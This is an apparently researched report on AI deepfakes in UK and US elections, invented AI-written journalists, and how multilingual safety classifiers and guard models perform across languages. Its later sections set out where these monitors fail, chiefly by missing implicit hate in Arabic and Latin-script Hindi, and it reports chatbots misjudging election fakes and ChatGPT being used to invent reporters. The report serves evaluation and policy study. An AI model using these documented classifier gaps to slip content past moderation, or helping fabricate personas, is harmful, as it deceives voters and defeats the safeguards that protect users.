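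The breadth of the question matters too. The Commission ran its own surveys, and its figures for May 2026 are much lower.

| Survey | Election | What respondents reported seeing | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission | UK general election, 2024 | A deepfake (seen or heard) | About 25% |
| Demos and Opinium | May 2026, whole UK sample | A deepfake or any AI-generated video, audio or image of a candidate or politician | 30% |
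| Commission | May 2026, England | Deepfake material | About 10% |
| Commission | May 2026, Wales | Deepfake material | 12% |

The English figure comes from Lowther and the Welsh one from Betteley (2026), in *Over half of Senedd candidates experienced abuse during election campaign*. (The Senedd is the Welsh parliament.) Sampling error in the Opinium survey is about two points either way, so chance can't explain a gap of 18 to 20 points. Most likely, many respondents had seen AI imagery that they would not call a deepfake.

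Full Fact's *From AI videos to dodgy bar charts* (2026) reports that an independent candidate for the Scottish Parliament shared two AI-generated videos of himself meeting voters, speaking at rallies and visiting a school. He had labelled them "illustrative" and admitted that the events were not real. A survey respondent could truthfully report having seen those videos, but the Electoral Commission would have had little reason to refer them to anyone.

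Full Fact's *The Elections Bill* cites a 2024 election survey by Ofcom, the communications regulator, in which 46% of respondents did not know whether they had come across a deepfake. Some people also doubt genuine pictures. During the 2026 campaign, the Scottish National Party lightened a billboard in a photograph of its leader, John Swinney, at a real event, and the resulting distortions made social media users question whether the picture was real.

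These explanations reconcile the two results, but they don't prove that the pilot caught everything. Respondents could remember still images and things they had seen in private groups, and some of those may have been harmful fakes that the software never examined.

According to the Commission's figures, fewer people seem to have noticed deepfakes in 2026 than at the 2024 general election, even though the tools had become cheaper and better. This fits the idea that people make fakes mainly when national power is at stake, but the evidence is weak because local campaigns get less attention and the wording of the questions may have changed. The figures for England and Wales are similar, although Wales was electing a parliament and England was electing councils and mayors. This may be because people in both countries see the same posts about the same party leaders.

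### Misleading bar charts and other old problems

Full Fact, a fact-checking charity, published more than 15 fact checks in the five weeks before the vote. Some concerned AI, including a fake image of the Reform UK MP Sarah Pochin and a fake video of voters in the street declaring support for Reform and another party, Restore. But its largest investigation examined misleading bar charts in local leaflets. It found more than a dozen leaflets with misleading, unsourced or poorly supported claims about how people were likely to vote.

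The bar charts are better evidence for the general worry about thin monitoring than any of the deepfakes. There is often no good data on local voting intentions, so a resident who receives a leaflet with a chart showing a two-party race has no poll to compare it with. The leaflet also arrives by letterbox, so no software scans it. A party that can mislead voters this easily has little need for a deepfake, which would be more likely to cause a scandal.

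Full Fact also found it difficult to monitor thousands of candidates. It used AI tools to follow claims on many candidates' social media accounts and asked readers to send in local material. The tools found a Senedd candidate's incorrect statistic about youth unemployment, which the party deleted after the fact check.

Abuse was also far more common than deepfake referrals. In Wales, 54% of candidates who answered the Commission's survey reported harassment, intimidation or threats, according to Betteley.

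Outside elections, AI fakes had become a large part of fact-checkers' work. They made up nearly a quarter of everything Full Fact checked by October 2026, according to Full Fact's *What’s the harm?* (2026), which is close to the share that Lupa reported in Brazil for 2025. How much harm they do is a separate matter. Full Fact's *AI-Generated Misinformation in the UK*, written with the University of Westminster, assessed 112 AI-made or AI-altered items that people in the UK had seen tens of millions of times between January 2025 and March 2026:

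- 94 items (84%) gave a substantially false or misleading impression, while the other 18 were only narrowly inaccurate.
- 46 items (41%) had real potential to cause or contribute to a specific harm, such as unrest, financial loss or damage to health.
- 66 items (59%) had little or no such potential.

At least 48 of the items (43%) therefore misled people without being likely to cause a specific harm. The researchers also estimated that, of 58 possible outcomes, 39 could affect all or much of society, ten a particular community, eight individuals in general and only one a specific person. A fake of a council candidate would usually belong in that last category.

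That distribution is weak evidence against the idea that most harm from AI deception falls on local targets. The 112 items are not a complete sample, and a national fact-checker is more likely to come across a fake that millions have seen. The ratings measure potential harm, and the data ends before the May campaign.

### What a referral could achieve

Rangarajan did not report how quickly the Commission found the ten items, how long they stayed up or how many people saw them, so the success rate is unknown. On the evening of the vote he said the Commission had worked quickly with partners to remove false information, but other cases show that referrals may achieve little.

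In October 2025 a fake video showed George Freeman, a Conservative MP, defecting to Reform UK. Freeman reported it to London's Metropolitan Police, who replied that it did not meet the legal test for a crime (Mortimer, 2026, *Ministers Reject Ban on AI Deepfakes of Politicians*). The Online Safety Act probably covers only sexual deepfakes of politicians. Someone who appears in any other kind can sue for defamation, but this is expensive and the account that posted it is often anonymous. When members of the House of Lords called for a ban in late 2026, the government refused, arguing that there was no reliable way to tell whether AI had made something.

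Platforms can also refuse to take content down. An AI-generated video falsely showed a Scottish Labour councillor making inflammatory remarks about refugees. According to Monaghan's *Big Tech is failing our democracy* (2026), Meta insisted that the video broke no rules and needed no AI label, and left it up until the company's Oversight Board ordered its removal. The video may predate the May campaign, and nothing connects it with the ten referrals.

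Someone noticed the fake in both cases, but neither the MP nor the councillor could get it removed quickly through official channels. An MP can at least expect national reporters to publish a denial, while a councillor depends on whatever local press is left.

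## United States: local races and small newsrooms

A 2022 advertisement mocking Adrian Perkins, then the mayor of Shreveport, was one of the first known deepfakes in an American political race. Perkins lost, and he thinks the advertisement was part of the reason. His case is weaker evidence than it seems that AI harms concentrate where human monitoring capacity is thinnest.

### The advertisement Perkins could not answer

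In the advertisement, a school principal scolded Perkins for failing to keep communities safe and create jobs. A rival political action committee paid to air it on local television. Perkins's small team decided to ignore it and keep campaigning. “You had to pick and choose where you put your efforts,” he told Swenson and colleagues.

Perkins is certain that the advertisement affected his campaign, but he calls it only one of many reasons for his defeat. He finished outside the top two in the first round. Suppose 50,000 people voted, half of them saw the advertisement and one viewer in 50 abandoned him because of it. He would have lost 500 votes, or one percentage point, which would change the result only in a very close race. The one-in-50 figure is a guess. Perkins can't tell from his own experience how the race would have gone without the advertisement, but a poll that compared viewers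 with similar non-viewers could have produced an estimate. The effect may well be small, since political advertisements usually don't change voters' minds about candidates, according to Scott Babwah Brennen, who directs New York University's Center on Technology Policy (Jackson, 2026, *Questions over AI campaign parodies rise as regulations struggle to control it*).

The advertisement also carried a label saying that “deep learning computer technology” had created it, and few viewers can have believed that the mayor was back at school, so there was no deception to detect. Shreveport was not short of journalists, since it has a daily newspaper and several television stations. More fact-checkers would not have helped Perkins, who lacked the capacity to act because he did not have the money to reply.

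### AI advertisements in the 2026 midterms

The fullest count of AI in American political advertising comes from the Wesleyan Media Project, a university research group that tracks election advertisements. It published its first results in May, in *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* (2026). By then it had found 33 AI advertisements, 20 of which had first run since the beginning of April.

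For *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026), the Wesleyan Media Project looked for AI ads by following news reports, searching for AI disclaimers and watching for AI imagery in the advertisements it was already tracking. It covered broadcast television, internet-connected television and digital platforms, and took spending estimates from AdImpact, a company that tracks political advertising. The project considers its totals an undercount because AI use can be impossible to spot and no federal rule requires a label.

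*Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that the group had found 220 advertisements in 34 states by 11 October. In the whole 2024 campaign, the group had found less than $50,000 of spending on AI-generated ads.

| Count published or ending | AI advertisements | Spending (million dollars) | Share with an AI disclaimer |
|---|---|---|---|
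| 28 May | 33 | 19.7 | 48% |
| 4 September | 164 | just under 80 | 31% |
| 11 October | 220 | 137 | 27% |

After the election, Deck (2026) reported that political campaigns had spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms.

These totals do not separate federal, state and local races, but they still allow a rough comparison. In 2026 Americans voted on 35 Senate seats, 435 House seats and 36 governors, or 506 contests. The country has roughly half a million elected local officials. If only a tenth of those posts were on the ballot, there were 50,000 local contests. If AI advertisements had been equally common per contest in both groups, only about two of the 220 would have concerned Congress or a governor. *The AI attack-ad nightmare is coming true* (Solender, 2026) describes AI advertisements in six such contests. Recorded AI advertisements were therefore more common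 per contest in races for Congress and governor than in local races.

Much of that gap must come from the way campaigns advertise. Spending on the 220 advertisements averaged about $620,000 each, far more than most school board candidates could spend. Spending on all advertisements had passed $7 billion by late October, according to the Wesleyan Media Project's *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races* (2026), so AI advertisements accounted for roughly 2 to 3% of the total if the two figures cover similar races. A fake posted for free in a town's Facebook group would not appear in these figures.

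### Senate deepfakes and local ones

In Georgia, the Senate Leadership Fund, a group aligned with Senate Republicans, ran a series of deepfakes of the Democratic senator Jon Ossoff getting beauty treatments. They carried no AI disclosure, and Georgia law did not require one. Ossoff demanded that the advertisement come down in an interview on C-SPAN, a national public-affairs network, Solender reported. After an earlier deepfake of him, his campaign had said it would not use deepfakes that show opponents saying things they never said, according to The Express Tribune (2026).

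James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas, was a target several times. The American Prospect reported that the Senate Republicans' campaign committee released a deepfake of him reading out old social media posts he had really written, with “AI Generated” in tiny letters in a corner. An advertisement by his opponent, Ken Paxton, went further by recombining real remarks, removing some of their context and changing some of the wording, according to Walker (2026) in *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election*. Solender reports that the fake Talarico also defaced a Bible with crayon.

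In the Republican House primary in Kentucky's 4th district, a deepfake advertisement showed Representative Thomas Massie dining, holding hands and checking into a hotel with two left-wing congresswomen, according to Axios' *An explosion of AI deepfakes is redefining American elections* (2026). Massie lost, but campaigns and outside groups spent $33 million on the primary and Donald Trump had endorsed his opponent, so his defeat is no better evidence of what a deepfake can do than Perkins's was.

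The best-known local example of 2026 came from Los Angeles, where a viral video showed Spencer Pratt, a candidate for mayor, as Batman taking on California's political establishment. Walker described the cartoonish Pratt advertisements as closer to memes than to deepfakes. They promoted a candidate rather than inventing a scandal about one. Los Angeles also has nearly four million residents and a large press corps, so it is a poor example of a thinly monitored town.

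Below that level, many of the known cases involve candidates improving their own image. Swenson and colleagues described three from before the 2024 election:

- A candidate for the Tennessee state senate used an AI headshot that made him look slimmer and younger.
- The re-election campaign of Philadelphia's sheriff promoted fake news stories that ChatGPT had written.
- Glenn Cook, a challenger for a seat in Georgia's legislature, filled his website with AI articles and pictures of smiling residents who did not exist, and used a clone of his own voice for podcasts.

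Cook had much less money than the incumbent. He said AI saved him enough time that he and his wife could knock on 4,500 doors. Poorer candidates in Brazil used AI jingles in a similar way, though invented residents are more misleading than a jingle.

A more harmful local case, unrelated to any election, began in January 2024 in Baltimore County, Maryland. A recording spread in which the principal of Pikesville High School seemed to make racist and antisemitic remarks. He received threats, and the school district put him on leave. In April police arrested the school's athletic director and accused him of making the recording with AI after the principal began investigating his handling of school money. The athletic director later took a plea deal. The recording harmed the principal for about three months, although people had suspected AI from the start.

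This case shows a gap in the argument that local targets are worth little to an attacker. A foreign government or a national party would gain nothing by targeting a high school principal, but a colleague under investigation may gain a great deal. Fakes made for personal reasons are likely to be spread across small places much as colleagues, neighbours and former partners are, and a count of campaign advertisements would miss all of these fakes.

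### Named contests by level of office

The table below counts the 2026 contests in which Axios, NPR, the Wesleyan Media Project's May release or a local news site in Massachusetts reported AI campaign content. The Massachusetts article, *AI-generated campaign ads raise concerns about misleading voters ahead of elections* (Lehman, 2026), found candidates for governor and the state legislature using AI video, audio and photographs.

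| Office | Contests in 2026 | Contests named | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Senate | 35 | 3 (Georgia, Michigan, Texas) | 9% |
| Governor | 36 | 6 (Georgia, Maine, Massachusetts, Michigan, New York, Pennsylvania) | 17% |
| US House | 435 | 2 (Kentucky's 4th and 6th districts) | 0.5% |
| State legislature | about 6,000 | at least 1 (Massachusetts) | about 0.02% |
| Local office | perhaps 50,000 | 1 (mayor of Los Angeles) | 0.002% |

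These are minimum figures from a few news reports, and the order of the rows is more reliable than the percentages. National reporters choose which races to cover, and Massachusetts's legislative races appear because a local site in Cambridge covered them. This recording bias inflates the difference, but the bias would have to be enormous to explain all of the difference. The British pilot's ten referrals among 25,000 candidates also suggest that serious fakes of minor candidates are rare.

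A database of individual fakes would be a better source than advertising totals or news round-ups. *Merging AI Incidents Research with Political Misinformation Research* introduced Purdue University's Political Deepfakes Incidents Database, which contains AI-made videos and images, cruder edits, and descriptions that researchers code by hand. Dividing the number of 2026 entries for each office by the number of candidates for that office would give incident rates that do not depend on advertising budgets. Fakes of famous people would still be more likely to be noticed.

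### Labels, satire and deception

About 59 of the 220 advertisements in the October count carried an AI disclaimer. In September, advertisements without a disclaimer made up 69% of the total and 78% of the spending, an average of about $550,000 each, compared with $345,000 for the labelled ones.

The share of advertisements with disclaimers fell from 48% in May to 27% in October. Some of that fall could come from a change in the search rather than growing secrecy. In May the project's own coders had only just started flagging suspected AI imagery, so the count relied more on disclaimers and news reports, which made labelled advertisements the easiest to find. As the coders caught up, they would have added mostly unlabelled ones, lowering the share even if campaigns' habits had stayed the same.

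A missing label does not by itself make an advertisement deceptive. Rogelberg (2026) pointed out in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* that AI can supply anything from a stock shot of a handshake to a candidate's likeness. The project did not sort its 220 advertisements into deceptive and satirical ones, so the number that could have fooled a voter is unknown.

Whether an advertisement discloses its use of AI is only loosely related to whether it misleads viewers. One attacking Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Michigan, had both a written and a spoken AI disclosure, but it also contained a fabricated family photograph that viewers could easily take for a real one. A New York advertisement showed the Tooth Fairy running out of cash because of the governor, Kathy Hochul, which viewers would know was invented even without a label. Paxton's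 advertisement depicting Talarico was among the most misleading, because viewers could not tell Talarico's real words from the altered ones.

Jackson reported mostly exaggerated satire in Michigan. The state is one of about 30 with rules on AI in election material, and its law had been used only once, when a state senate candidate sued over a false portrayal. One of the law's sponsors credited it with preventing worse. Brennen was less sure that such laws make much difference, since research suggests that voters rarely notice disclaimers. The single lawsuit could mean that there were few serious fakes or that candidates for minor offices cannot afford to sue.

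Publicity may deter deceptive advertisements more than the law does. In a poll by the foundation of the American Association of Political Consultants, 95% of likely voters said it was unacceptable for a campaign to make an AI video of an opponent saying something they never said, Greenwood reported. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told Walker that Paxton would probably have done better to present the quotations on their own. But voters can punish a fake only if somebody tells them about it. Talarico responded on NBC, and reporters called other targets' spokesmen for comment. A council candidate may have no reporter to call, so anyone who fakes a video of that candidate risks less backlash.

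Being able to reply may matter less than this suggests. Cailin O'Connor, a philosopher at the University of California, Irvine, told Walker that seeing a public figure do something bad can leave a negative feeling even when the viewer knows the footage is synthetic. If so, press attention only partly protects senators, and success rates differ less between their races and local ones than press coverage does.

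### The loss of local news

People who expect deepfakes to do the most harm in local races usually point to the decline of local newspapers. Senator Mark Warner of Virginia told Swenson and colleagues that voters may more readily believe false information about candidates they know little about.

Local news in the United States has clearly declined. Northwestern University's Medill journalism school, which counts American news outlets every year, found in October 2025 that 213 counties had no local news source and another 1,524 had only one. Together these are more than half of the country's roughly 3,100 counties.

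The link between a lack of local newspapers and undetected deepfakes is mostly inference. The strongest related study, by Heese and colleagues, examined corporate violations rather than political falsehoods. The main American examples come from Shreveport, Los Angeles, Philadelphia and Baltimore County, which are all covered by at least one daily paper, so the mechanism remains untested. Counties without a newspaper may have had few political deepfakes, or many that nobody wrote about.

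A local newspaper can notice and check a falsehood but still fail to reach enough voters. In 2022 the *North Shore Leader*, a small weekly on Long Island, questioned the sudden wealth of George Santos, a candidate for Congress who had invented much of his life story. The wider press largely ignored the matter until after he won.

Voters in small electorates may have met the candidates, so they might doubt a shocking video of one. Voters in Cook's race weren't sure what to make of his AI content and said they cared most about the candidates' values and outreach. One of Cook's supporters liked that he had visited her community three or four times, and a supporter of his opponent said he had felt more personal contact from the incumbent. Such contact would help little in a city the size of Shreveport.

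Researchers could test the mechanism by pairing counties of similar size and income, one with a newspaper and one without. They would search both counties' public Facebook groups for fakes in the same way and record how long each fake went uncorrected. If the claim is right, corrections should come later in the counties without a newspaper, even if the number of fakes is the same.

### Federal support for local election offices

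About 10,000 local jurisdictions run American elections, many of them with tiny offices. If someone fakes an announcement that a polling station has closed, the local office is the authority that can correct it.

The federal government withdrew some of its help in early 2025. In February, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which had assisted election offices since Donald Trump's first term, put 17 employees who worked with them on leave, the Associated Press reported. By March the agency had ended its funding for a national centre that shared threat warnings among election offices. The Justice Department also disbanded the FBI task force on foreign influence operations.

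Local offices lost monitoring capacity as a result, although most of the centre's work concerned hacking rather than fake videos. The effect on deception is hard to measure because every office lost the same support at about the same time. The best comparison would be between states that replaced the lost services and states that did not. However, a fall in recorded incidents after 2025 would not show that there were fewer attempts, because there are fewer federal staff to receive reports.

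Free AI tools are a poor substitute for the missing staff. Between February and August 2026, the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York, used AI tools to produce election fakes, including a picture of someone stuffing mail ballots into a drop box and a federal memo about millions of ineligible voters. It then asked chatbots whether the fakes were authentic. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that most chatbots got it wrong, even about images they had generated themselves. A county clerk or a town's only reporter who relied on a chatbot to check such a picture could vouch for a fake.

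### Invented reporters

Small newsrooms can also spread deception themselves. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that it had stopped Iranian operatives who were trying to place almost 100 fabricated stories in small and medium-sized outlets around the world. The operatives had used ChatGPT to invent seven reporters and write the stories under their names. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, said the stories seemed authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish, according to Ahmed.

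This is some of the best evidence that thin monitoring makes deception easier. An outlet with two editors and no fact-checker has little time to investigate a freelancer who offers clean copy, and each published story makes the invented reporter look more credible to the next editor. But Ahmed's account does not give how many pitches editors rejected, so the success rate is unknown. The operatives may have chosen small outlets because they expected fewer checks, or ended up there after larger ones turned them down, and either explanation would fit the claim. They may also have chosen those outlets to reach their particular readers, which would not fit it.

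The operatives' own software provider exposed them. Such monitoring protects small newspapers as well as large ones, but only from operatives who use a monitored service. Operatives who ran an openly available model on their own computers would have escaped it.

"Margaux Blanchard", an invented freelancer, had fooled much larger outlets a year earlier. In August 2025 Press Gazette, a British trade publication for journalists, reported that at least six publications, including *Wired* and *Business Insider*, had removed articles under that name, apparently because AI had written them. *Wired* later admitted that it had not properly fact-checked its article, a feature about couples who married inside the video game Minecraft. It also said that two AI-detection tools had classified the text as likely to be human-written.

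*Wired* had fact-checkers but did not use them properly on this story. Jacob Furedi, the editor who exposed Blanchard, ran a new and much smaller magazine, *Dispatch*. Blanchard had offered him a story about a secretive training site in Gravemont, supposedly a former mining town in Colorado. Furedi looked for the town and found no sign that it existed.

Each scheme's choice of targets fits its likely aim. A freelancer seeking fees has good reason to try *Wired* first, despite the higher risk of rejection, because large magazines tend to pay more. Operatives who want a respectable-looking page to share can get one from a small outlet, and the fee hardly matters to them.

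## Safety classifiers compared across languages

A platform with no moderators for a language can still run a safety classifier on every post in that language at little extra cost. A shortage of moderators would matter much less if classifiers worked equally well in every language. Text classifiers work better in some languages than in others, though the size of the gap depends heavily on the test. Detectors of cloned voices do badly on real social media recordings in most languages, including English.

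### How developers train a multilingual classifier

Labelled examples of harmful text are plentiful in English and scarce in most other languages. Researchers call a language low-resource if it has little digital text or labelled data for training AI. Bengali usually counts as low-resource despite having about 230 million native speakers, according to *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World* (Mustafa and Wu, 2026), a review of 37 sets of tests.

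Developers usually get around the shortage by translating English examples. Bansal and Mishra (2025), in *CREST*, did this for a small classifier that covers 100 languages:

1. They started with XLM-R, a language model that had already learned from text in 100 languages. It turns a sentence into a list of numbers, and sentences in related languages tend to get similar lists.
2. They translated one set of prompts into all 100 languages, averaged the numbers for each language and sorted the languages into eight clusters.
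3. They picked 13 well-resourced languages, including English, with one or two from each cluster. They then translated about 30,000 labelled English examples into the other twelve.
4. They added a final layer that outputs "safe" or "unsafe" and trained the whole model on the examples in all 13 languages.

The other 87 languages contributed no labelled examples, so the method relies on what the model learns from one language carrying over to another, for example from Hindi to Assamese. On Assamese tests, a version trained only on Hindi scored within one point out of 100 of a version trained on Assamese.

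Developers build guard models in much the same way, but start from a large language model, which generates its verdict as text. Mustafa and Wu report that PolyGuard, an open guard model for 17 languages, was trained on 1.91 million examples, 77% of them machine-translated from English.

### What translated English leaves out

Translation can change the harmful content of a text. While translating for one Chinese and English benchmark, ChatGPT refused some unsafe passages and altered others. *LinguaSafe* (2025), a benchmark in 12 languages, notes that translated prompts lead to significantly less toxic output than text written by native speakers. Its machine translations into Bengali had an error rate of 71%, which fell to 12% after a language model and human editors reworked them.

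Even a perfect translation of an English insult differs from what an abusive Tamil speaker would write, because it leaves out local slang and usually local subjects. CultureGuard, another guard model, uses India's Aadhaar numbers in place of American Social Security numbers but keeps the Western list of harms. An Indonesian benchmark needed seven categories of its own, including regional separatism and supernatural beliefs.

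People also mix languages. Singlish, the everyday speech of many Singaporeans, can combine English, Malay, Hokkien and Tamil in one sentence, and separate translations into each language won't contain such sentences. Scripts cause a similar problem. The standard script for Hindi is Devanagari, but much informal Hindi online is in Latin letters. Machine translation into Hindi normally produces Devanagari, so a classifier trained on translated text may have few examples of the Hindi that people type on their phones.

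Some harmful messages contain no suspicious words in any language. Sabadin and colleagues give the example of “don't tell your mum about our chats”, which could come from an adult grooming a child or from an older sibling planning a surprise present. Only the sender and the rest of the conversation distinguish the two.

### Five systems in eleven languages

Sabadin and colleagues tested five open systems on implicit hate and harmless look-alikes: the Qwen3Guard model that missed most of the Hindi hate, a smaller Qwen3Guard, PolyGuard, a toxicity classifier and the keyword list. Native-speaking experts wrote or validated the test cases, and the look-alikes included replies that quote hate to condemn it. The table gives results for English and the two languages that the guard models handled worst.

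| System | Harmless flagged: English | Arabic | Hindi (Latin script) | Hate missed: English | Arabic | Hindi (Latin script) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword list | 52.7% | 4.3% | 0.0% | 60.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Toxicity classifier | 51.8% | 43.9% | 57.7% | 42.1% | 51.7% | 18.6% |
| Qwen3Guard, small | 41.3% | 43.4% | 22.7% | 15.0% | 49.7% | 72.1% |
| Qwen3Guard, larger | 26.2% | 28.7% | 19.9% | 8.6% | 63.4% | 77.1% |
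| PolyGuard | 60.7% | 69.0% | 56.7% | 0.7% | 15.9% | 40.0% |

On Hindi hate speech, PolyGuard and the larger Qwen3Guard are both close to flagging messages at random. PolyGuard flags 60% of the hateful messages and 57% of the harmless ones, while the larger Qwen3Guard flags 23% and 20%. PolyGuard misses less of the hate (40% rather than 77%) because it flags more messages overall.

A measure called AUC removes the effect of how readily a system flags things. It is the probability that the system gives a randomly chosen hateful message a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one:

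$$\text{AUC} = P(\text{score of hateful message} > \text{score of harmless message})$$

Perfect ranking gives an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. The native speakers who checked the test cases gave yes-or-no answers, so their figure below is balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on hateful cases and on harmless ones. For yes-or-no answers, balanced accuracy equals AUC.

| | Nine other languages (average) | Arabic | Hindi (Latin script) |
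|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity classifier | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| Qwen3Guard, small | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Qwen3Guard, larger | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| PolyGuard | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Native speakers | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.92 |

The two larger guard models are far better than the small one in nine languages, but they are still near chance in Arabic and Hindi. Progress in guard models has therefore widened the gap between languages. In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the system did reliably worse than the native speakers. Three of the four exceptions were in French, where the native speakers had labelled 55% of the harmless cases hateful.

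Arabic and Hindi each have hundreds of millions of speakers. If safety classifiers' weaknesses in these languages carry over to real moderation, they could account for a large share of total harm.

That assumption is questionable, since these guard models are meant for chatbot requests. But none of the eleven languages is among the worst-resourced, so the test probably understates the gap for smaller languages.

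All three authors also have a commercial interest. Sabadin and Harding founded and help run Tuteliq, a company that develops systems for detecting harmful behaviour in conversations, and Kingston advises it. They did not test any Tuteliq products, and anyone can rerun their tests because the models and cases are public. The conflict of interest matters more for their untested argument that systems like Tuteliq's, which look for harmful behaviour rather than harmful words, would work more evenly across languages.

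### How large a gap chance produces

A ranking of languages always has a last place, even if the classifier treats every language equally. Sabadin and colleagues simulated ten equally served languages with 100 cases each and found an average gap of 9.2 points. The gap grows to 11.1 points with 20 languages, and it is still 4.6 points with ten languages and 400 cases each.

Researchers often express uncertainty by resampling their data many times and reporting the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. This method fails for the gap between the highest and lowest error rates. The gap can't be negative, so in the simulations the range never included zero, even when every language had the same true error rate. When the true gap was 10 points, the range contained it only 64 to 76% of the time. The remedy is to shuffle the results between languages many times and see how large a gap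 appears when language makes no difference.

For the hate-speech test, 9.2 points is too lenient a yardstick. The hateful statements in each language came from only about 20 templates, and a system tends to get all the statements from one template right or all of them wrong. Shuffling whole templates gives a fairer comparison, in percentage points:

| Gap between best and worst language | Observed | Expected by chance |
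|---|---|---|
| Larger Qwen3Guard, hate missed | 68.6 | 23.5 |
| The same without Hindi | 54.9 | 20.1 |
| PolyGuard, hate missed | 39.3 | 12.7 |
| The same without Hindi | 15.1 | 8.4 |
| Larger Qwen3Guard, harmless flagged | 11.2 | 11.6 |
| PolyGuard, harmless flagged | 12.3 | 12.6 |

The rates at which these two models miss hate differ across languages by far more than chance would explain. Their false positive rates vary about as much as expected by chance, so the models may flag harmless messages about equally often in every language.

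Most tests of safety classifiers are too small to compare languages reliably. If the error rate is 20% in one language and 10% in the others, researchers need about 200 cases per language to have a good chance of detecting the difference. If the rate in that language is 15%, they need about 800.

### Tests in African and Indian languages

Most other studies report a score called F1, which combines both kinds of error:

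$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Precision, $P$, is the share of flagged items that are harmful. Recall, $R$, is the share of harmful items that the classifier flags, or one minus the miss rate. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two and runs from 0 to 1. Zero is the wrong baseline for F1, because a classifier that flags everything scores 0.67 if half the items are harmful and 1 if all of them are.

Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues (2026), in *UbuntuGuard*, tested eight guard models and seven general-purpose models in ten African languages. They started from questions that health workers, teachers, lawyers and other experts in six African countries had written to provoke unsafe answers. For each question, GPT-5 wrote a policy of five to eight rules, and other models wrote one conversation that followed the policy and one that broke it. Google Translate then turned the policies and conversations into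 African languages. These are the F1 scores of six of the 15 models:

| Model | All in English | African conversation, English policy | African conversation and policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolyGuard | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Qwen3Guard (8B) | 0.64 | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| CultureGuard | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (20B) | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (120B) | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.52 |
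| DeepSeek-3.1 (general-purpose) | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.81 |

Fourteen of the 15 models did worse when everything was in an African language than when everything was in English. PolyGuard was the exception, but its score was 0.61. If half the conversations broke their policy, flagging every conversation would score 0.67.

Eleven of the 15 models did better when the policy stayed in English, and the largest gpt-oss-safeguard model gained almost 0.30. The operator of a Hausa chatbot might therefore recover some of the loss by keeping the rules in English. Poor translation may also explain some of the loss. Before filtering, the translated policies averaged 43 out of 100 for quality in Igbo and 49 in Nyanja. Abdullahi and colleagues discarded pairs in which either part scored below 70, but a translation that meets that threshold can still make a rule less clear.

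*Evaluating Multilingual, Context-Aware Guardrails*, a small test published by the software company Mozilla.ai, also found that the language of the policy matters. It used 30 questions about seeking asylum, in English and Farsi. When the policy was switched between the two languages, one guard model, Glider, changed its score for the same answer by at least two points on a five-point scale in 36 to 53% of cases. Another, FlowJudge, changed its score that much in at most 3% of cases, perhaps because it gave nearly everything a high score. Each model ran only once, so some of Glider's changes could be noise.

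UbuntuGuard also ranks the African languages, with error rates of 24% in Swahili, 42% in Luganda and 44% in Nyanja. This order is plausible because Swahili has more digital text than the other two. But the Luganda test set had 74 entries and the Nyanja set 39, compared with 435 for Swahili, so the two highest error rates are also the most likely to be distorted by chance.

Bansal and Mishra, of the guardrail company Repello AI, report a much smaller gap. Their larger model averaged 0.863 in English and between 0.826 and 0.863 in eleven low-resource languages that were not in its training data, including Hausa, Sinhala and Icelandic. At least three of the six tests behind these averages contain only harmful requests, so flagging too much can't lower a model's score on them. On the Aegis test, which mixes safe and unsafe examples, the average gap to English was 0.039, compared with 0.016 across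 all six tests.

Training directly in a language seems to shrink the gap further. In *IndicGuard*, Bramhecha, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) trained a guard model on about 25,000 examples in each of ten Indian languages. On average, it scored only 0.012 below English on users' prompts and 0.010 below on chatbots' replies. In six related languages it wasn't trained on, such as Nepali, Sanskrit and Konkani, it scored between 0.75 and 0.84, compared with about 0.88 in the ten training languages.

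In both studies, the training data and the non-English tests were machine-translated. The small gaps therefore show that a classifier can handle translated Marathi text almost as well as English, but not how it would handle what people in Pune write to each other. Bansal and Mishra's larger model scored only 0.57 on an untranslated test of culturally specific harms, and they cite their weaker results on that test as a sign of this problem.

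IndicGuard's false positive rate is almost unknown. Bramhecha and colleagues report that it never flagged a safe prompt in XSTest, a standard set of 450 prompts, 250 of which are harmless but sound dangerous. However, their percentages are consistent with only one of the 450 prompts being counted as safe, which suggests a labelling error.

### Neglect or difficulty

A safety classifier can do badly in a language because developers have put little work into that language, or because the language is harder for the classifier even with equal work. Most of the evidence points to the first explanation.

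Native speakers had no special trouble with the Arabic and Hindi cases. The toxicity classifier, an older type of system, ranked Hindi in Latin letters better than any of the three guard models did, so software can handle such text. Mustafa and Wu report that WildGuard, a guard model built for English, scored 0.79 on Singlish and 0.02 on Tamil in a test made for Singapore. The Tamil score means that it flagged almost none of the harmful Tamil text, which is unsurprising because nobody designed it to read Tamil.

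Developers' reports suggest the same. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (2025) looked at 24 leading language models with published system reports. Twenty supported a wide range of languages, but developers reported safety training and adversarial testing in several languages for only five.

A classifier can score higher in a low-resource language than in English. In a competition to detect hate speech in four languages, the best system scored 0.85 in Bodo, a language of north-east India, and 0.81 in English. The Bodo examples were easier on average and annotators agreed on them more often, so careful labelling may have made up for the lack of data.

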